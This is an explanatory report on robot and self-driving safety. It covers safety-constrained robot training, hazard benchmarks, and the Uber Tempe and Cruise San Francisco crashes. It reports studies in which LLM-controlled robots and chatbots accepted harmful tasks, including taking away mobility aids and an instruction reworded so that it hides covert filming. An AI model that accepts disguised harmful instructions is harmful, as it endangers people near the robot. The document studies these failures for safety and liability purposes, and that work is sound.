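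A limit of this kind is much weaker than the rule that kept the arm half a metre from people. It caps the average number of violations per run, and Zhang and colleagues set the cap at 20% of the average for a robot trained only on the task. For finding objects, that allowed about 2.3 violations per run. The robot trained under this limit averaged 1.9, so it complied while still bumping into things. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the simulated rooms, its average rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the cap.

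The choice of training rooms mattered as much as the formula. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the fragile objects and awkward corners, the same method produced 5.0 violations per run, slightly more than the ordinary penalty did in the full set of rooms. The robot had seldom met the hazards it needed to learn to avoid. A developer could therefore write a good objective and still sell a dangerous robot if it trained the robot in rooms with few hazards.

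Another experiment gave the robots tasks they almost never completed. The version trained only on the task averaged 71.7 violations per run, often because it kept colliding with things while making no progress. The version with the limit averaged 2.2 and tended to stop after a short search. This may be the most useful result for the safety of people near a robot that is failing at its task.

None of the study's five types of hazard involves a person. The researchers also ran the trained software on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles during a pick-up task much as it had in simulation, but they reported no failure rate for the physical tests.

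According to a later paper, *ShieldVLA* (2026), limits on average safety cost often leave some violations or make robots too cautious. Its method estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe outcome. The robot pursues the task while it can, but when it is close to losing that ability, it concentrates on getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the method reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

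*VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot is running, without changing the trained model. This is closer to the half-metre rule, and an integrator could in principle add the layer to a model that another company trained. Training is itself a risk, because a robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore has the robot practise in video predicted by a model, where a collision hurts nobody. However, the robot learns only about collisions that the video model predicts correctly.

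A high success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes simulated robots that finish the task but break a safety limit on the way. In one run, the contact force jumped above its limit and fell back within a single control step, a spike that could injure a person. In another, the robot moved something that should have stayed put and left it out of place until the end. Both runs would count as successes if they were scored only on whether the right object ended up in the right place.

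Other tests try to separate the causes of failure. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight VLAs in simulation and separates physical limits from the understanding of danger. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) uses 66 simulated scenarios to cover 13 hazard categories, including excessive force, contradictory instructions and changes in lighting. Separating the causes would help investigators, because a robot that hits things only when the light changes probably has a sensing problem, while one that hits them in good light with a clear instruction may have a poor objective or poor training.

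### Recognising a dangerous instruction

Many robots also use a language model to interpret instructions and plan how to carry them out, and a model that does not recognise a danger is unlikely to plan around it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical dangers. The original version drew some of its situations from hospital injury reports. The second, ASIMOV-2.0, covers injury risks in written scenarios, risks that develop over the course of a video, and the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use.

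*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every leading model tested had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, and newer models may do better. Models did better with dangers described in writing than with those shown in video, and small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in data centres. This last difference is a problem for designers because a robot that depends on a distant computer may react late or lose its connection.

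The 30% figure describes answers to test questions, not a physical robot's movements. In one part of the test, for example, models mark points on an image and are scored on whether those points comply with the safety instructions. *ARC* also presents ASIMOV as only one of the three layers that robots need, so stressing the gaps helps its argument. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

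An older study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), tested instructions that are harmful in themselves. It told four chatbots from December 2023 that they controlled a robot and had them rate a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful. HuggingChat accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's CoPilot accepted 1. All four accepted an instruction to take mobility aids away from the people using them. The study used only text and ran each prompt once.

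The wording of an instruction strongly affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A user is unlikely to name the crime, whether they mean harm or have misspoken without realizing that the instruction describes one.

The study's second measure is harder to accept. It counts a model as unsafe if the model rates a harmful task as feasible, and failures ranged from 4 for CoPilot to 17 for ChatGPT. But the prompt for this test told the models to rate only how difficult each task was. Poisoning someone is feasible, so a model that rates it as feasible is accurate. The measure makes more sense for a robot whose planner goes ahead with any task the model rates as feasible. When the prompt also told the models to judge whether each task was acceptable, the share of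 wrong decisions fell from about a fifth to about an eighth. Developers could make that change in an afternoon, although it would not make these models safe.

For Azeem and colleagues, one dangerous failure is enough to keep a general-purpose robot out of use until someone finds and fixes the cause, much as an aircraft maker would ground a prototype. They add that zero failures would not prove a robot safe.

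*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) examines movements instead of written ratings. It gave 13 robot models instructions or scenes that could lead to harm, for example to someone's hand or through fire, electricity or a fall. Ten model families had an unsafe-action rate of 100% under the strictest criterion. This result is less alarming than it looks, because the test counts almost any predicted movement as unsafe, even moving the gripper away from the hand, and counts staying still as safe whatever the reason. The test does show that these models hardly ever respond to a dangerous instruction by staying still, so a company that uses one needs some other way to stop the robot.

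### From test scores to injuries

A benchmark's violation rate doesn't measure how often a robot will injure people, because test designers fill their scenarios with hazards, while a real robot may go for hours without meeting one. Suppose a robot meets one hazardous situation a day, mishandles 30% of these situations (the ASIMOV figure), and injures someone in one of every 20 that it mishandles. It would then injure someone about every 67 days. If a separate safeguard caught 99% of the mishandled situations, the interval would grow to about 18 years. All of these inputs except the 30% are invented, but they show that a dangerous robot and a fairly safe one could have the same benchmark score.

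The calculation also assumes that the safeguard is independent of the model, and a safeguard that relies on the same camera as the model will add little protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier on its own. The comparison is a good one as long as the safeguards don't all fail in the same situations.

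Differences between simulated objects and human bodies make it even less certain that benchmark scores predict injuries. A benchmark could count a knocked-over cup and a broken finger as one violation each, and researchers can learn little from simulated rooms without people about how workers behave around a robot. Researchers could check this by comparing benchmark scores with injury records for robots that run the same models, but few such robots have worked among the public for long enough.

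Comparisons within one simulator are more reliable than the absolute rates. SafeVLA tested its robots on the same tasks and counted violations the same way, so the large gap between the training methods probably reflects a real difference in how carefully the robots moved. Some of that benefit should carry over to a physical robot, though its size could be quite different.

Such results could matter in court even if they predict injuries poorly. A claimant could use SafeVLA as evidence that a safer design was feasible, since the limit on violations did not reduce the success rate. The developer could reply that a result from simulated kitchens does not prove the method would have worked on its robot. Published failure rates may also help a claim for failure to warn, because a developer that has seen them cannot easily argue that the risk was unknown.

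## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber, the ride-hailing company, had added its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat alone behind the wheel. Uber wrote the software and decided how to test it, so it was both developer and deployer.

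The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months. The figures in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), replace those in its preliminary report.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. It recorded the following:

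| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
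| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software kept mispredicting where she would go. It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object that had not yet moved, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted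 that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle would. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, she walked across that lane, which was about 4 metres wide, and the software never predicted that she would continue into the next.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from a person's measured speed that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this failure to classify her correctly partly to the lack of a crossing. That explanation is hard to follow, because the NTSB also found that the system could identify pedestrians away from crossings. The missing goal explains the wrong predictions better than it explains the wrong classifications. Keeping the tracking history would probably have helped in either case, since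 an object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a hazard whatever its class.

Uber had good reason to expect this situation. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road where there was no crossing. The company also used motorised dummies to train its drivers for such encounters.

### One second without braking

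At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or the safety driver took over. The company said it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, the same concern that pushes designers towards a high braking threshold. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began.

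The car was already slowing for a planned right turn, so its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the one-second suppression. At an average of 41.85 mph, it travelled about 18.7 metres (61 feet) in that second. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the second began and less than 4 metres from her when it ended.

Once the suppression ended, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

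Earlier braking might have saved Herzberg, though removing the suppression alone would not have been enough to stop the car. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the deceleration needed to stop from 19.3 metres per second (43.2 mph) in 22.3 metres:

a = v²/(2d) = 19.3²/(2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

That is above Uber's limit but slightly below the 9.0 metres per second squared that police estimated the car could achieve on that road. The brakes would also have needed to reach full force almost at once, but Uber had restricted how fast braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the system needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach Uber's limit.

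A rough calculation suggests that, with both restrictions, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster brake build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, and the car would have had about a third of the energy it actually had at impact. The one-second suppression is the best-known flaw in the design, but the slow build-up of the brakes also mattered, and the system had already lost more than four seconds to wrong predictions.

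### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. Footage from an inward-facing camera showed that she looked at that spot for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her longest look of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap.

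She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television show from 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car entered public roads, until 9:59, a minute after the crash. The phone was in the console, out of the camera's view, but her gaze and the streaming records together are strong evidence that she was watching it.

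An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. The driver may have had nearly a second longer than this, because the board appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact, but a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at its original speed.

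Investigators who visited the site at the hour of the crash found that people could see considerably more than the car's video showed. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which seems to support Vasquez's statement to police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Four days after the crash, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres. That was more than twice the car's distance from the site when it left the bend, although an officer who is looking for someone has an advantage over an ordinary driver.

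### How Uber ran the tests

With better safeguards, Uber's software might not have injured anyone. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving. Fortune (2019) reported an early federal finding that the car's automatic braking had been disabled to prevent erratic behaviour. According to the final report, Uber restricted its own emergency braking because of false alarms, but switched off Volvo's because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Uber fixed both conflicts before it resumed testing in December 2018, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

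Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if Vasquez had done nothing, the car would have missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

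Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The system's stated limits also raise some doubt about the result. It could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the test car was going slightly faster than that when the brakes would have acted. It could reduce the speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave an impact at about 15 mph. A test by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, gave the simulation some support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

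Uber's test cars originally carried two people, a driver who watched the road and a passenger who noted unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to record. The company said this allowed it to run more test cars. A second person might not have seen Herzberg, since watching for pedestrians wasn't their main job, but their presence would have made it much harder for the driver to watch a television show.

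Uber rarely checked what its lone drivers were doing. Supervisors could review video from the inward-facing cameras, but usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

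Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. An experienced safety manager might have noticed that several decisions, each with a plausible reason, all depended on the driver. The software held back the brakes because its designers expected her to intervene, and Uber had removed both the backup braking system and the colleague who might have helped her.

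### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works), all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

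The statement of probable cause lists Vasquez first, but 11 of the report's 19 findings concern Uber's system or organisation, including its later improvements, and only two concern what she did. The order does not rank legal blame, because the board does not assign fault. Federal law also bars the board's reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because he considered it predictable.

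Herzberg was outside a crosswalk, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crossing. Arizona law required her to give way, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. The central reservation had signs against crossing, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs.

Arizona did not require companies testing with a person in the car to submit an application or safety plan, so no state official had reviewed Uber's decision to use one driver. The NTSB recommended an approval process and noted that, in late 2019, other companies could still test the way Uber had.

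### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune. The family did not have to prove in court that the driving system had a design defect. Even at trial, they might not have needed to, because Uber employed Vasquez and would normally have been liable for her negligence. Uber could have argued that Herzberg's own fault should reduce the damages.

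The criminal case against the company ended in March 2019. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and sent the case back (Polk, 2019). She also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Insurance Journal, *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash*, 2019). Her office had doubts about the video of the collision as displayed, according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death*.

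Polk did not explain why she cleared Uber, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she thought the design was reasonable or saw no way to prove a crime. She decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Prosecutors may have had much of the same evidence, but they did not have the board's finding that Uber's safety culture had contributed to the death.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty to an "undesignated" felony, which can become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.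 She also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies, according to *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023), a page from the radio show Armstrong & Getty.

### The case for holding Vasquez responsible

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road, Newsday reported. Uber had also given her the second person's note-taking, but she had nothing to record in the moments before the crash. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on pedestrians who step into the road, and its phone ban was in the policy booklet it gave drivers. Arizona law also forbids watching video while driving.

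The safety driver's conduct also went beyond the ordinary lapse of letting her mind wander after half an hour of watching a car drive itself. She put the phone in the console before setting off, and the show was playing before the car reached a public road. If the law excused her because the job was boring, other safety drivers would have less reason to do it properly. She was, in practice, the main protection for pedestrians, who had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. The company had told the state nothing about how it would protect them.

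### The case that Uber made her lapse likely

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The board cited studies that found this effect in air traffic control, industrial monitoring and other settings, and had itself found it in earlier crashes of cars with driver assistance. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its human supervisor less reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, about 820 miles in total, and each successful trip was some evidence that she could safely look away.

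The driver may also have come to expect a warning from the car. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the emergency, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the suppression would have given her only 1.2 seconds. That is less than half the time she had needed earlier that evening, although people can react faster when they see a danger. Uber's emergency plan worked only if the driver was already watching the road, and Uber did little to make sure that she was.

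Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made a similar point about driver assistance in a TRT World article on a prosecuted Tesla driver, *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*. He argued that the law should hold people accountable when they fail to control a two-ton vehicle, but also that engineers could be expected to know drivers will rely too much on such systems. The second argument is stronger against Uber than against a carmaker that sells to the public, because Uber chose, trained and paid its drivers, had a camera pointed at them, and had already caught 18 of them using phones.

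Complacency explains why Vasquez stopped paying attention to the road, but it is a weaker excuse for watching a television show. Uber was also at fault. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but Volvo's automatic braking or software that kept track of Herzberg's earlier positions might have too. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, which made her what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls.

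When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it put two people in each car and limited speed to 25 mph and time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Tempe, the same system would have alerted Vasquez and a supervisor when Vasquez looked at the console for 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg.

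## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise robotaxi that ran over and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had no safety driver. Cruise, about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), wrote the software and ran the taxi service, so it was both developer and deployer, as Uber had been in Tempe. Contractors in Arizona could connect to a car that needed help, but nobody watched each car continuously.

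Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state after blacking out parts of the engineering analysis. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and judged the company's engineering more harshly than either firm had.

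### Two collisions in three seconds

The robotaxi waited at a red light in the right-hand lane of Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green and both cars set off, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Video shows her waving, possibly at that traffic, and she did not appear to look towards the Nissan.

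The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. When she landed, the robotaxi was about 6.6 metres from the point where it would hit her and travelling at 18.4 mph. It sped up slightly, sent its first braking command half a second later, and struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. Its left front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

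The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. The software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the collision. If it had not registered a fault, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

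### Whether the robotaxi could have missed her

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a system that reacted only once she was there would have had to brake immediately. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. It checked those paths only for conflicts with its own route, not with each other.

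After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline, which left the robotaxi 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and the car needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop. It seems to have compared the total with the 2.9 seconds available, but a braking car takes longer to reach a person than one at constant speed. The NTSB also appears to have missed this in Tempe. A driver who responded to the first collision in 2 seconds would have started braking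 0.9 seconds before impact, just in time to avoid her, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her. Most people would probably have done no better than the robotaxi, but the quickest might have avoided her.

Koopman also criticises the car's behaviour before anyone was hurt. While the woman crossed its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this a potential breach of California's traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect the pedestrian, so Cruise could argue that a sound prediction was enough. Koopman's better argument is that she might have seen the Nissan and run back. If the robotaxi had stayed at 5.5 mph until she left its lane, it would then have been slower and about 4.6 metres further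 back, and would probably have had room to stop when the Nissan threw her in front of it.

### A fallback that assumed nobody was under the car

After a collision, Cruise's software made the car pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

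Pulling over is sensible after most collisions. A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for robotaxis that got stuck in San Francisco's streets. Pulling over is meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though Koopman points out that the risk need not actually be minimal. When a person is under the car, any movement is dangerous, and a blocked lane is a minor nuisance by comparison. The rule to pull over did not account for that danger, much like the misspecified objectives in the robot experiments.

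The car responded wrongly because its software misjudged the woman's position. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used the last tracking data from before the impact. She was lying so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane.

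The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong estimate, and Cruise might not have discovered the problem until another crash.

### The wrong estimate and the missing check

Better sensing would have prevented the dragging, and so would a rule against moving until someone had established where the injured person was. Cruise's post-collision software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, so it had already treated the collision as one with a person. The car then drove off without a reliable position for that person.

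The braking threshold described earlier also applies to whether a stopped car should move. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. When the car has hit a presumed pedestrian and its sensors have lost track of them, the probability is surely much higher.

The contractors in Arizona could also have checked the scene, but the car was already pulling over when they connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. One later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help. Cruise could have limited the wait to collisions that might have involved a pedestrian, since waiting after every minor collision would cause more of the traffic jams it was trying to avoid.

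The check matters more than the sensing error because it would also protect people when a later estimate is wrong for a different reason. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. It found no broken hardware or software fault that could have contributed. In product liability terms, this suggests a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect, because the system did what its designers built it to do.

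### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It had never sold the cars, so it had no owners to notify and could install the updated software itself. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists Cruise as the manufacturer of the defective component, so no outside supplier shared responsibility for it.

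According to Cruise, a car with the new software would have remained stationary on 2 October, but the filings do not include an explanation of how. The update might make the car look for a person underneath it, wait for a remote operator, or classify this type of collision correctly. Only the first two would supply the missing check.

The recall was also narrower than the concerns that led to the federal investigation. NHTSA had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall dealt only with what a car did after a collision, so it did not address the acceleration towards the crosswalk or the failure to react to the Nissan.

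Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. The accident fits the higher rate better, although a single event is weak evidence. At the higher rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one such collision every ten weeks on average.

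### Dividing the injuries between the first driver and Cruise

San Francisco police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and concluded that the driver was "most at fault". Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have occurred without the hit-and-run driver. None of the pedestrian's injuries that night would have occurred without that driver, but this doesn't determine who should pay for each injury.

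The Nissan driver was responsible for the first impact, though perhaps less so because the pedestrian crossed against the signal. He also bears much of the responsibility for the second, because another car may well hit a person thrown into traffic. Cruise's share depends on whether a reasonably designed system would have braked when it recorded a collision in the next lane. That share would probably be small if a jury compared the robotaxi with ordinary drivers, and larger if the jury held Cruise to the industry's claims of superior sensors and reactions.

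Cruise is mostly responsible for the dragging. The robotaxi had stopped, and the woman would have avoided the further injuries from dragging if it had stayed there. Cruise could say that the Nissan driver left her helpless in the road, but he could reply that he had no reason to expect a stationary car to drive off with her underneath.

Koopman objects that blaming the first driver, even if he deserves it, does not reveal what was wrong with the robotaxi. He is right about the engineering, because robotaxis routinely encounter bad driving and their designers have to plan for it. A court, however, has a different task, which is to divide the damages.

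Dividing the pedestrian's injuries by cause would be difficult in practice. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, which is evidence that the dragging caused or worsened some of her wounds. It could be much harder to tell whether a broken bone came from the Nissan, the robotaxi's wheel or the dragging as the robotaxi pulled over.

Because the driver disappeared, it matters whether liability is joint or several. In California, liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, is joint, so any responsible party can be made to pay all of them. Liability for pain and suffering is several, so each party owes only its own share. Suppose a jury found $2 million in economic losses and $3 million for pain and suffering, and put 50% of the fault on the driver, 40% on Cruise and 10% on the pedestrian. Cruise could have to pay $1.8 million for economic losses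 (all but the pedestrian's 10% share) and $1.2 million for pain and suffering, or $3 million in total. If the driver never paid, the pedestrian would bear the remaining $2 million, although only $500,000 of that reflects her own fault.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise's executives spent the night of the accident trying to correct early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met state and federal regulators later that morning.

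Cruise planned to play the full video in those meetings and answer questions. Connection problems interrupted the video, and in the meeting with NHTSA an employee paused it at the moment of impact and did not resume it. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco officials did see the full video that afternoon, and they asked about it.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency's reporting order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Ten days after the accident, he filed the second without a lawyer's review, stating that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM pressed it to do so. Journalists received a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, and a statement that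 the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of 3 October. However, the firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Ten months after the firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, although companies also make such admissions to avoid a trial.

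### Penalties and the end of the service

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, which the department had learned about from another agency. State regulators also said that the cars posed a danger to the public, according to *NHTSA*, an Associated Press article (Chapman, 2024). Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

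The fines all concerned disclosure:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information about the accident |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | False report to NHTSA |

NHTSA's order also required quarterly meetings and a plan for better crash reporting. The order runs for two years, and Products Liability Law Reporter notes that the agency may extend it for a third. The prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years, during which Cruise had to cooperate with investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. If Cruise broke the agreement, they could take the charge to court.

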